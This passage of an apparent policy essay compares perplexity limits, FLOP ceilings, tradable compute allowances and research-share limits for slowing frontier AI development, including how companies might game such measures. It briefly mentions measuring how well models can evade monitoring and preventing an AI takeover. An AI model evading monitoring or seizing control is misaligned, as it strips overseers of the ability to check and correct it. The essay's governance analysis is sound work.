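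He expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity on OpenAI's test reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, where a model typically gives the right next token a probability of about one half. He doesn't know what they will be, and warns that developers may not be testing for them.

Better algorithms would not loosen a perplexity limit as they loosen a compute ceiling, because a developer using them would reach the limit with fewer FLOP. Mowshowitz quotes a commentator who prefers perplexity to compute alone for this reason. Developers could not trade a perplexity limit, since there is no total to divide among them. But a regulator could use it in place of a per-run ceiling while companies traded compute under the aggregate cap.

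The companies would first need a common scale. Anthropic divides each word into more tokens than OpenAI does, which makes its models' perplexity per token look lower (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models both give a word a probability of one quarter. If the first treats the word as one token, its loss is 1.39, while if the second splits it into two, its average loss per token is 0.69, although it predicted the word no better. Measuring loss per character on the same text would remove this difference, and Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project think an outside body could fairly easily provide a shared test.

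They worry more that companies could manipulate the measure. A company could train an excellent model that never produces the letter Z. The model would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, so it would appear to be far from the limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but there are subtler ones, such as training the model to predict several tokens at once or adding data that makes its predictions worse in a way that is hard to undo. Auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

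Kaplan also doubts that loss can serve as a limit by itself, though he values it for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), sets out his objections. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, because loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Companies could easily make their loss scores worse without weakening their models. They would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make a model's behaviour depart from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of simulated training tasks for this stage, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

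Kaplan would therefore also track what the finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures would have to cover models that a company has not released. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's charts included three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

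A FLOP ceiling that counts every stage of training does better than a perplexity limit on two of Kaplan's three points. It covers reinforcement learning, and a company cannot change how many operations its chips performed by adding odd data. But it does not account for better algorithms, whereas a perplexity limit does if they improve pretraining. Because the two measures fail in different ways, a developer would find it harder to get around both than either one.

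### Progress that builds up behind a limit

Both kinds of limit share a problem that Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. While a limit is in force, a company's researchers can keep discovering better methods that they are not yet allowed to use at full scale. If the government later relaxes the limit, or the company breaks it, capabilities could jump almost to where they would have been without it. Someone outside the agreement could also get the unused methods through theft or a leak.

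Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would do good as it stands. A delay is harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained, and governments may lift the limit gradually or never. Larsen and colleagues consider the limit weaker than other ways of slowing AI, and would support it much more strongly if it also restricted the build-up of unused algorithms.

Tradable allowances could create a second overhang. Suppose the leader buys 60 allowances a year, uses 25 for a single run and banks the other 35. If the government lifts the ceiling at the start of the third year, the leader can use 130 allowances in one run, 70 from the bank and 60 from that year's purchase. The sulphur statute also let companies carry unused allowances forward, but this was harmless for local concentrations because the air standards were permanent. If a compute ceiling is temporary,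 allowances should expire, or the ceiling should rise in small steps.

### A limit on what one company may hold

A ceiling of 25 units on each training run leaves the leader free to use 60 in total. California's carbon market, by contrast, limits the total number of allowances a company and its affiliates may hold at once, so that nobody can corner the market. A large emitter may exceed the limit with allowances it needs to cover its own emissions.

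The exemption is harmless for carbon, but in a compute market it would defeat the purpose of the limit, which is to restrain the company that uses the most compute.

Suppose the regulator combines the ceiling of 25 with a holding limit of 30, so the leader can buy only 10 units. If it does one run of the maximum size, it has 5 left for everything else. If it uses all 30 for research, its progress is 20% faster than before the sale, compared with 64% faster if it held 60.

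The ceiling would still be needed even with a holding limit of 25, because companies could pool or bank their allowances. The ceiling applies to the run itself, so it would limit the run either way. The holding limit also covers experiments and inference, which the ceiling does not.

The sulphur statute left antitrust law in force for sales of allowances. A similar provision might stop a developer from buying compute allowances only to keep them from rivals. It would be much less useful against a developer that used its allowances, because running a large research programme does not in itself break competition law.

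### A limit on each company's research

Dean and Larsen's plan of November 2026 would restrain research directly. Companies would log all their computing, and people and AI systems would sort it into work that improves capabilities and work that does not. Work that improves both capabilities and safety would go in the first group. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals, an estimate of the error, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as not improving capabilities. An outside auditor would check them.

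In their example, research on capabilities falls from 64% of a company's compute to about 20%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. The company keeps all its chips and earns money with most of them, which makes the plan easier to accept than a cut in total compute. Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% limit would bring an extra year, which they think is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover. They think governments should use that year to agree on something more durable, such as Plan A.

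They worry especially about two kinds of cheating, partly because a company could do both without lying outright. It could have research done on outside compute that its accounts do not cover, or it could classify capabilities work as something else. They recommend that each report state explicitly that the company has done neither. They suggest publishing the figures under California's SB 53 at first, then moving them into financial disclosures or another channel where false statements carry real liability.

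The plan has no allowances, and a company could not buy another's unused share. But if developers can use only 20% of their compute for research, one that goes from 20 units to 60 may use 12 for research instead of 4, and its research speeds up by the same 64% as it would without the limit. The limit slows the whole field but does not stop a purchase from increasing the buyer's lead.

A fixed ceiling on each training run works better with a holding limit. The table shows the effect of adding the rules one at a time, for a leader that buys as much compute as the rules allow, up to 60 units. Training counts as capabilities work, so the share limit applies to training too.

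| Rules in force | Largest possible run | Most the leader can use for research and training |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate cap of 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Also a ceiling of 25 | 25 | 60 |
| Also a holding limit of 30 | 25 | 30 |
| Also a research share of 20% | 6 | 6 |

Once the research share is this low, the ceiling of 25 no longer affects the leader, because the leader has only 6 units for all its research and training. The ceiling still guards against mistakes in the accounts. Auditors may disagree about whether a small experiment improved capabilities, but a 25-unit training run is hard to misclassify.

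The regulator could also give each developer a fixed amount of research compute, say 4 units, that it could neither sell nor exceed. Buying allowances would then not increase a developer's research compute. The five developers could trade the remaining 80 units for serving customers and other permitted work, with little direct effect on who builds the most capable model. This would depend on keeping the two uses separate, which is not always possible. In Dean and Larsen's example, the company trains its models on some of the work it does for customers, so buying allowances to serve customers could still help its research.
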